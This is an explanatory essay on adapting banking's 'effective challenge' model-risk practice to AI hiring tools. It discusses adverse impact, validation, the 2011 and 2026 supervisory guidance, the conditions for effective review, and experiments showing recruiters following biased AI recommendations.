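# Effective Challenge of AI Hiring Models: Competence, Independence, Influence and Incentives

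## Hiring models and the banking origin of effective challenge

Effective challenge is a practice from bank supervision in which people who understand a model, and have no stake in its approval, look for its faults and get it changed. American bank supervisors made it a guiding principle in 2011, with lending, the valuation of securities and capital requirements in mind. Legal writers have since proposed it for hiring models, which are software that turns data about job applicants into a score, a rank or a recommendation. Under their proposal, an employer would treat this software much as a large bank treats a credit model, as a simplified and fallible statistical tool that someone has to challenge before it goes into use and keep challenging afterwards.

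### What a hiring model does

An employer might advertise a job and receive 1,000 applications. A CV ranker extracts facts from each CV (job titles, years of experience, qualifications, skills), compares them with the job description or with the records of people the employer hired before, and gives each applicant a score. The software sorts the applicants by score and passes the top 200 to a recruiter, and nobody reads the other 800 CVs unless someone decides to.

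The volume of applications explains much of the demand for hiring models. Goodman (2025) observes in the University of Colorado Law Review that one-click applications bring organisations far more CVs than they used to receive, enough to overwhelm any human-resources professional. A ranking model shortens the list of applicants, and effective challenge is about whether the right ones remain on it.

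CV ranking is only one kind of hiring model. Scored tests, which descend from employers' older paper tests, convert an applicant's answers or performance on a timed exercise into a number. Interview scoring software analyses a recorded interview, usually the words and sometimes the voice or face, and rates the applicant on traits or skills. The newest kind is a language model, the general-purpose text software behind chatbots, instructed to rate or summarise an applicant from the CV and job description. The employer may never have trained that model on hiring data, and the same CV can get a different rating on a second run.

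Employers often use several of these tools in a row, so a distortion early in the chain limits what anyone can fix later. In *Five Human Best Practices To Mitigate The Risk Of AI Hiring Tool* (2025), Justin Donoho of the law firm Duane Morris gives the example of a CV screener that removes most applicants from one group. Even a perfectly fair interview tool cannot bring them back. The screener's applicant pool in turn depends on who saw the advertisement. He therefore advises companies to start correcting at the first tool and work forward.

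The developer builds the model and the vendor sells it to employers, though the two are often the same company. The recruiter uses the model's output to draw up a shortlist, and the hiring manager, who runs the team with the vacancy, chooses from it. The applicant supplies the data and usually learns neither the score nor the reason for it. The reviewer is a person or team whose job is to challenge the model. A recruiter who thinks the model has ranked one applicant wrongly can override it for that applicant, while the reviewer examines how it treats all 1,000 applicants and asks whether the employer should be using it, or using it in this way.

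The employer still has that job when it buys the model. According to Donoho, employers remain responsible for the decisions their tools make, including tools from vendors. Jackson Lewis' *The Right Time for Bias and Validation Testing for AI Is Now* (2026), another law firm's advice to employers, warns against assuming that a vendor's general statements about fairness or accuracy hold for the employer's own use. It recommends asking early in the purchase what data the tool uses, what assumptions it relies on and whether anyone has audited or validated it.

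### The basic measures

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants are men and 500 are women, and the ranker passes 120 men and 80 women. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the model passes to the next stage, which is 24 per cent for men and 16 per cent for women. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 16 divided by 24, or about 0.67.

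*Adverse impact* means a substantially lower selection rate for a legally protected group. In American practice, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of it, so a ratio of 0.67 would attract attention. The four-fifths mark is only a rule of thumb. Donoho points out that a smaller gap can amount to adverse impact and that a larger one sometimes does not.

*Validity*, a different property, is the degree to which a score predicts or measures what the job requires. Employers can check it by comparing candidates' scores with how well they actually do the job, as SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, recommends. If people who scored 90 do no better at the work than people who scored 60, the ranking does not predict performance, however sophisticated the software is.

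A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If the employer replaced the ranker with a random selection of 200 applicants, men and women would pass at about the same rate and the impact ratio would be near 1, but the selection would have no validity. A ranker with a ratio of 0.67 might still predict performance rather well. Under American discrimination law, an employer whose model has an adverse impact may still defend it by showing that the selection method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Donoho adds that the employer should look for a less discriminatory alternative that is about as valid, and use it if one exists. A reviewer who knows only the impact ratio therefore cannot tell the employer whether to keep the model.

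### Model risk and validation

Banks call the general problem model risk. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the deposit insurer's version of the 2011 guidance, defines it as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs". The definition covers two different failures, incorrect outputs and the misuse of outputs.

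A model may be wrong because of errors made anywhere between design and implementation, including in the choice of data, the assumptions or the code. A CV ranker might fail to parse two-column CVs and so lose half of an applicant's work history. Or its developer might have trained it on the employer's past hires, so that it scores applicants higher for resembling people earlier managers liked, which may or may not have much to do with ability.

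A sound model can also do harm when it is used for the wrong purpose. A ranker that works well for warehouse supervisors may be close to useless for call-centre staff, and an employer that uses it for call-centre vacancies has a model risk problem even if the software has no bugs. Bank supervisors noted that banks deliberately extend models to new products, and also misuse them without noticing because the market has changed since the model was built. Similarly, once job applicants start to polish their CVs with language models, a feature that used to separate careful applicants from careless ones may stop doing so. Tests of the software alone will not find misuse, so a reviewer also has to look at how recruiters use the scores.

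The supervisors expected model risk to grow with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of its possible effects. They also told banks to look at models together, since several models that rest on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time. If an employer's test, CV ranker and interview scorer all learned from the same past hires, their results are hardly independent.

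The banking definition of model risk does not fit hiring in one respect. The adverse consequences that the supervisors listed in 2011 were all harms to the bank, namely financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to its reputation. They argued for objective validation on the grounds that the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk. When a CV ranker wrongly drops a good applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and the employer may never find out about it. Anyone who applies the banking approach to hiring has to widen model risk to cover harm to applicants, and has to allow for that harm affecting an employer much less directly than a bad loan affects a bank.

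Validation is the testing and analysis that establish whether a model works as intended and where it fails. The 2011 guidance divided it into three parts, which apply to hiring fairly easily. *Conceptual soundness* concerns the design, meaning whether the ranker's inputs have a defensible connection with the job and whether the data behind it resemble the people who now apply. *Ongoing monitoring* checks that the model keeps working after it goes live, as applicants, jobs and software versions change. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened, which for a ranker means comparing scores with later performance at work. The supervisors wanted banks to validate purchased models as well as those built in-house, starting before first use, and to review them at least once a year. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or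 allow it only under tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest part to carry out for hiring models. The employer learns how the people it hires from the 200 perform, but learns nothing about how the 800 would have performed. Lenders have a similar problem, because a bank never observes whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. But a lender knows for certain whether a borrower defaulted, while an employer mostly has managers' ratings, which are opinions and may reflect the same preferences that shaped the earlier hiring data.

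### The bank guidance from 2011 to 2026

Bank supervisors had been writing about models for some time before they used the term "effective challenge". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin on credit scoring models in 1997. Like a CV ranker, a credit scoring model takes information an applicant submitted and returns a score that determines whether the application goes further.

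In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader, jointly developed guidance on model risk management. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. It covered the development, validation and governance of all kinds of models across a bank, and it named effective challenge as a guiding principle for managing their risk. Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, and incentives were stronger when the challengers were independent of the developers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which recounts this history, reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in June 2017 with technical changes. The FDIC did not expect it to apply to institutions with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

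On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas, including the point that a sound model becomes dangerous when someone misapplies it. It also keeps effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and organisational standing, but the agencies now present it as one part of sound model risk management and no longer as the guiding principle.

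The new guidance is less demanding than the 2011 text and is aimed at fewer banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to organisations with over $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller ones only if their models are unusually prevalent or complex or their business goes beyond traditional community banking. It mostly describes what "sound practice" involves, where the 2011 text repeatedly said what banks "should" do. The timing of reviews now varies with the model instead of being yearly, and a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it puts suitable limits on that use. The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they add in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

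The definitions also became narrower. Model risk now means adverse *financial* consequences, so the official concept is even further removed from harm to rejected job applicants. A "model" must be a complex quantitative method, which excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A filter that discards every CV without a degree would not count as a model, though it might reject more people than any model that ranks applicants.

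The exclusion that matters most for hiring is in another footnote, where the agencies left out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some autonomy) because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed this narrow scope at a public event on 1 May, saying that the guidance applies to traditional models and basic AI applications. A scored test or a CV ranker built on conventional statistical learning is the type of model the agencies had in mind, whereas a language model that reads CVs and writes ratings is a type they excluded. They added that a bank's ordinary risk management should guide the controls on any tool outside the document, so the exclusion is not permission to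 leave such tools uncontrolled.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following the Trump administration's usage. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC accepts that conventional validation may fall short for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, that change frequently or that depend on another company's underlying model. All three conditions apply to a language model that screens CVs. The OCC also cautions against treating human oversight as a formality, and says a designated reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, modify or halt what the system does. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For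 "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the April guidance still governs everything else.

### From banks to employers

Bank supervisors' vocabulary was applied to hiring some years before anyone proposed adopting their whole system. In October 2021 the consultancy Charles River Associates published *Managing Discrimination Risk of Machine Learning and AI Models*, which lists employee hiring and retention among the uses of predictive models and applies the supervisors' 2011 definition of model risk, word for word, to all of them.

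Sonderling and Gavoor (2024) made the full proposal in *A New Approach to Measuring AI Bias in Human Resources Functions*, a Seton Hall Law Review article. A draft was circulating in 2023, and in November of that year Keith Sonderling was a sitting commissioner of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work (Fisher Phillips, *AI Bias in the Workplace*, 2023). His term ended in August 2024. Aram Gavoor was an associate dean at the George Washington University Law School and a scholar of administrative law, according to *AI & Antidiscrimination*, a Federalist Society panel he took part in.

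A 2023 draft paper proposes that employers adopt the financial industry's model risk management structure to remedy AI bias in human resources. Its abstract claims that the work is the first to offer such a solution. It predicts fewer discrimination charges at the EEOC, a more stable regulatory environment for firms, and less discrimination, whether in intent or in effect. The argument relies on the premise that the structure "has proven successful" in finance since the 2008 crisis. The abstract gives no measure of that success, and one would be difficult to construct because model risk management was only one of many changes at banks after 2008. Even if the premise is right, success at preventing losses to banks is only indirect evidence that the structure would prevent unfairness to applicants.

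Sonderling's view of AI helps explain the choice of remedy. After he left the EEOC, he argued at an industry conference that properly implemented AI could reduce bias in hiring, and that the problem lies more with humans than with software. TechTarget's *Ex-EEOC commissioner* contrasts this with the public messages of the commission, which emphasised AI's potential to make bias worse and called some vendors' tools "snake oil". Model risk management suits his view because it is designed for organisations that will keep using models and need to use them well.

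Donoho's article, published in the Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law and republished by Duane Morris in May 2025, turns the proposal into a checklist for corporate lawyers. He takes the phrase "guiding principle" from Sonderling and Gavoor and asks employers to set up a governance structure that lets people challenge the model effectively "by selecting, auditing, and tuning it". The structure needs competence, independence, influence and incentives, with outside consultants where the employer lacks the resources. The checklist includes a validation department separate from human resources, whose staff receive bonuses that depend on the defects they find.

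In Donoho's scheme, selecting means comparing competing models on adverse impact and other measures before choosing one. Auditing means checking the chosen model at least once a year for outright discrimination, adverse impact, validity and less discriminatory alternatives. Tuning means changing the training data, the model or its predictions in response. These steps give the people in charge much more control than a recruiter who glances at a recommendation and approves it, because they can change the model for every applicant. Donoho also repeats a warning from Sonderling's earlier work that a change which reduces adverse impact on one protected group can increase it on another.

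His conclusion that "AI hiring tools designed to comply with antidiscrimination statutes will comply" is more confident than his own checklist warrants. The claim is close to true by definition if "designed to comply" means that the design succeeded, but doubtful if it means only that somebody tried. The supervisors whose principle he borrows were more careful, writing in 2011 that a bank cannot eliminate model risk even with skilled modelling and robust validation.

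Both articles appeared before the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance. The withdrawal changes little in law for employers in general, because bank guidance never bound them. The lack of supervision is a bigger obstacle to applying the banking approach to hiring. Examiners may review a bank that neglects its models, and they can still act on unsafe practices under the 2026 text. Most employers have no such examiners, so whether anyone challenges their hiring models depends largely on the employer's own arrangements.

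## What effective challenge means

An employer that wants its hiring model challenged can easily end up with something that only looks like challenge, such as a consultant running tests that nobody reads or a committee approving the CV ranker after a presentation by its vendor. Bank supervisors' definition of effective challenge excludes both.

### The parts of the definition

In the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC later adopted, the supervisors described effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes".

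Critical analysis means examining the model itself. Reading the vendor's description of a ranker and finding it plausible is not enough. The supervisors wanted reviewers to examine the developer's evidence and run further tests where necessary, and they warned against treating the developer as an objective or sole source. An informed reviewer needs to understand both the modelling and the business that uses it, which in hiring means statistics and recruitment.

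Objective people have no stake in whether the model passes. The supervisors were mainly concerned with motive here, but even an honest developer may need someone else to challenge the work. Greg Kirczenow, who manages AI model risk at the Canadian bank RBC, told RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research institute, that people find it very difficult to see their own biases and that a developer may need a second set of eyes.

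Effective challenge differs from most criticism because it must produce change. The change can be to the model, such as new training data or a different cut-off, or to how it is used. For example, an employer might keep a ranker for warehouse supervisors but withdraw it from call-centre vacancies. The change must also be "appropriate", because a reviewer with authority but a poor grasp of the problem can make a model worse.

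A review that leaves a model unchanged may still be effective, provided it would have led to a change if the model had been faulty, because the supervisors wrote of people who *can* produce changes. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the supervisors suggested looking for a pattern of actual cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. If an employer's reviewers have approved thirty models without changing any, the models may all be good, but the employer has little evidence that its challenge works.

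### Three lists of conditions

The supervisors also listed what effective challenge depends on, and they changed that list between 2011 and 2026. The lawyers who brought the idea to hiring have a third version.

| Condition | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance | Donoho, following Sonderling and Gavoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Technical knowledge and modelling skills | "Appropriate expertise" | Knowledge of both human resources and AI development |
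| Independence | Not a separate condition; separation from development strengthens incentives | Enough to stay objective | A validation department outside human resources and apart from in-house developers |
| Influence | Authority, stature and support from senior management | Organisational standing and influence | A chief risk officer, or equivalent, at the head of that department |
| Incentives | Separation, pay and corporate culture | Not in the definition | Bonuses and promotion that depend on the defects reviewers find |

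In 2011 the supervisors wrote that independence helps align reviewers' incentives with the purpose of validation and is "not an end in itself". They said a bank should judge independence by actions and outcomes. Separate reporting lines might support it, but a bank could have other ways to prevent bias.

The agencies reversed this arrangement in 2026, adding independence to the definition and removing incentives, pay and culture. Conflicting incentives now appear in the governance section, as an example of a conflict of interest between groups such as developers and validators. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

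The new wording leaves out any incentive for reviewers to look hard for a model's faults. The omission arguably changes little, since a reviewer who earns a bonus for each approved model hardly has "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But independence only removes a reason to approve a bad model, and a reviewer with no stake at all may do the minimum.

The outside consultants Donoho adds to the four conditions are better understood as a way to obtain competence, and perhaps independence, than as a fifth condition. On incentives, he quotes Sonderling and Gavoor, who argue that nothing motivates corporations more than avoiding investigations, fines, class actions and bad press, and he concludes that reviewers' pay should depend on the faults they find. That conclusion needs another step, because a company's fear of lawsuits does not automatically motivate the analyst who decides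 whether to run one more test. Pay is one way to give the analyst that motive.

### Why each condition might be necessary

None of these texts contains a full argument that every condition is necessary, but one can be put together from their reasons:

1. Challenge is effective only if a fault in the model, where there is one, leads to an appropriate change.
2. Review brings about that change only if the reviewer looks hard enough to find the fault, understands it, judges it fairly and gets the organisation to act.
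3. Reviewers do not keep looking hard without incentives to do so.
4. Reviewers do not understand a model's faults without competence.
5. Reviewers do not judge a model fairly without independence from the people who build, sell and use it.
6. Organisations do not act on unwelcome findings unless the reviewer has influence.
7. Effective challenge therefore requires incentives, competence, independence and influence.

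The first premise comes from the definition, and the second is close to a description of reviewing. The other four are generalisations about people and organisations that have exceptions. Some reviewers are conscientious without any reward, and some developers are harder on their own work than an outsider would be. These exceptions rule out strict necessity, so the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that an employer lacking one of the conditions cannot *rely* on its challenge being effective. The supervisors were about as cautious in 2011. They wrote that incentives are stronger when challenge is separate from development, and that challenge "may fail" without influence. Donoho makes the stronger claim that effective challenge "requires" the conditions.

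Imagined cases can show whether each condition adds something the others don't. Suppose that four employers use the same CV ranker, which treats a break in employment as a sign of unreliability and so marks down many people who took time off to care for children. For office jobs, its impact ratio for women is 0.67. Each employer lacks only one of the four conditions, a different one in each case.

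A hospital group's reviewers lack competence. They come from internal audit, have the board's support and earn more if they find problems. They notice the gap between men and women but cannot trace it to the employment breaks. They guess that the ranker uses first names and order the vendor to remove them. The ranker never used them, so the scores stay the same.

An insurer's reviewer is a skilled statistician who can stop any model and receives a bonus for every serious defect she finds. She lacks independence because two years ago she worked on the model that ranks applicants and designed its feature for measuring employment breaks. She tests honestly and at length for the errors she can imagine but, just as when she built the feature, it does not occur to her that a break might mean something other than unreliability.

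A retailer's reviewer finds the fault in its hiring model, explains it correctly and recommends a remedy, but he has no influence. The head of recruitment thanks him, points out that the Christmas hiring season starts in a week, and files the report without acting on it.

The reviewer at a logistics firm has the skill, independence and authority to challenge a hiring model, but nobody rewards or even notices a thorough review. He runs the standard test on all the firm's vacancies together, gets an impact ratio of 0.85 and signs the form. With another day's work, he would have tested the office jobs separately and found an impact ratio of 0.67.

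The fault survives in all four cases, but a more self-critical statistician might have caught it at the insurer, and a more curious one might have caught it at the logistics firm. It is much harder to see how good character could have helped the hospital's auditors or the retailer's reviewer. Competence and influence therefore seem nearly strictly necessary, while independence and incentives mostly make challenge dependable rather than a matter of luck. Because these cases are invented, they can test only the logic of the list. Finding out how often real reviews fail in each of these ways would take evidence from real reviews.

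### Objections to the four conditions

*The conditions overlap.* The 2011 guidance treated independence as supporting incentives, and Donoho covers independence and influence in one checklist item. Competence also tends to bring influence, since colleagues listen to people who are usually right. If the conditions overlap in these ways, dividing them into four looks arbitrary.

In the imagined cases, the insurer's reviewer had every financial reason to find faults but still lacked independence, so good incentives do not guarantee independence. The remedies also differ, because a course in statistics will not give the retailer's reviewer the power to delay a launch. Someone could reasonably divide the list another way, but an employer needs it to include every cause of failure.

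*The conditions are not enough.* A fifth employer's reviewer might satisfy all four but have only three days to review the ranker, and the vendor might refuse to disclose what data it used for training. The challenge would probably fail. Influence may get a reviewer more time and better information inside the organisation, and under the 2011 guidance, banks were to assign appropriate resources to validation and model owners were to provide the information it needed. But a reviewer's standing with the chief executive means little to an outside vendor. The supervisors recognised that banks might not see a vendor's code and would then have to rely more on indirect tests, such as changing the inputs and observing the outputs.

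Some faults are also hard for anyone to detect. Even a competent reviewer with authority, for example, cannot know how rejected applicants would have performed, because no record exists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, says effectiveness depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's ability and the interventions available. The objection therefore holds against anyone who treats the four conditions as sufficient. They describe the reviewer and the reviewer's place in the organisation, but effective challenge also requires time, information and detectable errors.

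Effective challenge protects the wrong party when applied to hiring, because bank supervisors defined model risk in terms of harm to the bank, while a bad hiring model mainly harms applicants. The employer in the example still fills its vacancies from the 200 people the ranker passed. If they are good enough, it may lose almost nothing by overlooking better applicants.

The difficulty extends beyond a narrow definition of risk to what counts as an "appropriate" change. A reviewer who meets all four conditions and judges the ranker by the employer's interests might recommend adjusting it until the impact ratio for women rises just above four-fifths. That would probably reduce the employer's legal exposure and could count as fully effective challenge by the bank's standard, even though people with employment breaks, including men, would still lose marks for them.

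One possible reply, based on Sonderling and Gavoor's argument, is that the law turns harm to applicants into a cost for the employer through investigations, fines and lawsuits. But it does so only partly. Discrimination law protects particular groups, so a ranker that is equally useless for everyone may be lawful, and applicants who never learn their scores will find it hard to sue over them.

A better reply follows from the supervisors' own reasoning. They considered challenge from a model's users weak because users seldom question results that favour them, so they told banks to seek criticism from outside the line of business. With a hiring model, the whole employer is such a user. It gets a cheap shortlist, while the harms fall on applicants, who have no part in the decision. The same reasoning therefore supports writing applicants' interests into the reviewer's standard, and perhaps bringing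 in someone from outside the employer. An employer can adopt such a standard, but nothing in the banking concept obliges it to. The objection rules out copying the bank version unchanged, and adapting it depends on somebody having a reason to do so.

### Validation, audits, overrides and appeals

Several other practices produce criticism of hiring models, and employers could mistake any of them for effective challenge.

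The closest concept is validation, which the 2011 guidance treated as one aspect of effective challenge. Validation produces findings about whether a model works, whereas challenge also includes getting the organisation to respond and may extend to whether the employer should use a model at all. The boundary blurs when a developer tests her own ranker, discovers that it loses half of every two-column CV and fixes it, because she was informed and produced a change. The supervisors accepted that developers and users may do some validation work most effectively, but they insisted that an independent party review it critically and carry out additional work. The developer's fix is good validation, and it becomes part of effective challenge when someone without a stake in the ranker has examined what she did and looked for what she missed.

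A bias audit has a narrower purpose. Jackson Lewis describes it as a check on whether using a tool is associated with materially different outcomes for different groups, and distinguishes it from validation testing. New York City requires certain employers to obtain one within the year before they use a covered tool. According to SHRM's *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*, employers there must publish the findings on their websites, and the audits cover race and gender. An employer can complete such an audit, publish poor results and leave the model unchanged. Brookings' *Auditing Employment Algorithms for Discrimination*, which examines early published audits of hiring systems and the incentives around them, concludes that auditing will not produce accountability on its own.

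But suppose a newspaper reports the poor ratio and the embarrassed employer retunes its ranker within a month. The published audit supplied evidence and some of the influence, but somebody else still had to supply the critical analysis. The outside auditor did not need to know why the ratio was low, and the employer got no guidance from the publicity about what to alter. Whether the change was appropriate depends on who investigated the cause afterwards.

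In candidate-level review, a recruiter checks the model's recommendation about one applicant or one shortlist. Even a recruiter who corrects every error on the shortlist does nothing for the 800 people below the cut-off, and the ranker will make the same errors next week. Candidate-level review is harder to distinguish from a challenge to the model when a recruiter overrides the ranker forty times, always for applicants with employment breaks. The 2011 guidance told banks to record and analyse overrides, because a high rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means that the model needs revision. The forty overrides therefore count as model-level evidence only if they reach someone who can put them together and change the ranker; otherwise they help only those forty applicants.

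An applicant who appeals against a rejection has a very strong motive to challenge the model and is independent of the vendor. But she usually knows nothing about the model and has no power over it, and she can act only after the harm. Her appeal might reveal that the ranker misread her two-column CV. If the employer only restores her application, the appeal helps her alone. If the employer also finds the other applicants with two-column CVs, repairs the software and scores everyone again, her appeal has started an effective challenge, carried out by the employer's own staff. Which of these happens depends on whether the employer passes appeals to its reviewer.

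### Other accounts of effective oversight

Academic writers on human oversight of AI have developed their own lists, largely without reference to banks. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a risk if some available action would avert it (causal power), and if the person knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), is able to carry the action out (self-control), and wants to do so (fitting intentions). They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met.

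Causal power corresponds closely to influence. They exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody considers what the overseer does. The retailer's reviewer, whose report went into a file, had a pseudo-option. But their threshold can be lower than the one for effective challenge. For a tool that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and forward problems to the provider. Under the bank supervisors' definition, forwarding a problem would count only if the provider or the employer then acted on it.

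They deliberately leave competence off their list because they regard it as a cause of the other conditions, making a person more likely to gain knowledge, keep control and use power well. Epistemic access is broader than competence in that it covers information as well as skill. The reviewer whose vendor withholds the training data is competent but lacks epistemic access, so including epistemic access addresses part of the objection that the bank conditions are not enough.

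Independence is not on the list either, but two other problems bear on it. One is role conflict, which Sterz and colleagues illustrate with a human-resources manager who has to reduce unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to reduce unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager's intentions may no longer fit the role of overseer. The other is anchoring, where a person who sees the system's answer first pays more attention to whatever agrees with it. Anchoring distorts what the overseer notices rather than what they want, which is further reason to doubt that independence is only a matter of incentives.

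Self-control, by contrast, has no counterpart in the banking texts. It includes staying attentive through a dull task and not being too exhausted to act. Bank supervisors probably had little reason to mention it, because validating a model is a project that ends in a written report. It matters more for a recruiter who has to review dozens of recommendations in a day.

Much of the difference between the lists comes from their purposes. Sterz and colleagues describe the state a person has to be in, while the supervisors describe what an organisation can arrange. An employer cannot give a reviewer fitting intentions, but it can decide what to pay for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, similarly suggests that satisfying, motivating work may make appropriate intentions more likely. The academic list achieves its completeness by being somewhat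 vague. It says an overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues, who treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an overseer who lacks any one of them is not responsible for it. An employer that appoints a reviewer without causal power therefore cannot pass the responsibility to that reviewer when the ranker does harm.

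Johann Laux, who writes on the governance of AI, groups the difficulties into two: overseers may lack competence, and they may have harmful incentives, whether from boredom, lack of time, self-interest or an auditor's wish to be hired again. He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that both will happen, just as democracies limit terms of office because they do not fully trust officials. His principles are mainly for public institutions, though he thinks they may also apply to private ones. One is to rotate auditors so that they do not grow too close to the companies they examine. However, he notes that auditors need time to acquire skill and experience, and rotation can take that time away. More independence may therefore mean less competence, so an employer cannot assume that it can strengthen all four conditions at once.

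Laux also separates overseers who help make the original decision from those who can only correct it later, and he places auditors in the second group. A reviewer of a hiring model does not fit neatly into either group. She corrects past decisions when she examines last year's shortlists, but if she gets a cut-off changed before the ranker goes into use, she affects the original decision about every later applicant, including those whose CVs no recruiter will open.

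## What review of individual recommendations catches and misses

Candidate-level review is probably the cheapest safeguard an employer can add, because recruiters already open applicants' files. If recruiters checking each recommendation could notice and correct every fault in the ranker, the employer would not need a separate review of the model. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with professionals, members of the public and the records of a Danish recruitment agency, and their results seem at first to conflict.

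Two opposite tendencies could undermine a recruiter's review. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice without enough thought, especially when it agrees with what the person already believes, so a biased model's faults go uncorrected. *Algorithm aversion* is ignoring such advice even when it is good, so the recruiter loses the benefit of a fair model.

### Professionals who knew the model used gender

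Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, looked for both habits in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. To create a pool of applicants whose ability they could measure, in February 2023 they had several hundred members of the public in Italy and Germany add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would come in the top 30 per cent. The "fair" model used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

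That summer 1,411 professionals, half from human resources (HR) and half from banking, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR participants earned money for each sum their chosen applicants had solved correctly. The bankers chose borrowers, and the models for their task were trained on a game about repaying money. Across both professions, 460 participants worked without AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one.

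The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade beside each characteristic, so participants could see that the model added marks for being a man and deducted them for being a woman.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. Those who had the fair model showed less gender bias in their choices, but their nationality bias remained. The participants' own preferences probably explain the difference. Asked beforehand what mattered to them, they rated gender the least important characteristic, whereas Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones. Even when a model ignores nationality, a recruiter can override it to favour a compatriot, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants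 did override the fair model to suit their own preferences.

Thirteen participants, too few to represent the profession, volunteered for follow-up interviews and workshops. When their company's interest conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. Their account differs from automation bias, because a person can notice that a recommendation is unfair and accept it anyway. The payment scheme encouraged this by rewarding participants for finding people who were quick at sums, but not for fairness. Training recruiters to spot bias would not help much if they already see it and think their job is to follow the model.

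The stakes were low, however. HR participants earned about €6 on average, and nobody's career depended on their choices. In real hiring, recruiters have to think about employment law, colleagues and rejected applicants, any of which might make them more careful.

### Biased recommendations between equally good candidates

In the next experiment, at the University of Washington, participants had to discover the bias for themselves. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs. Two came from qualified white men and two from equally qualified men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth came from an unqualified candidate and was included to check attention. Participants had four minutes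 to choose three people to interview. Anyone who chose only qualified candidates therefore had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other.

The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, a simulated AI recommended candidates with no racial bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers copied the moderate bias from three real language models they had used to rank CVs. With severe bias, the AI recommended both qualified candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for eight well-paid occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, averaged over the three comparisons.

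| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants treated the two sides alike. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed it so closely that their rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they resisted in only about one decision in ten, or about one in seven for eight low-paid occupations.

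Kyra Wilson, the lead author, summarised the result in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025): "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But participants mostly went along with the obvious bias too. An exploratory analysis in the paper suggests that some of them resisted mainly the kind of bias they expected. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, a severe bias that matched common stereotypes (white men for the well-paid jobs, other men for the badly paid ones) shifted choices by about 4 percentage points, while a severe bias in the opposite direction shifted them by about 49 points.

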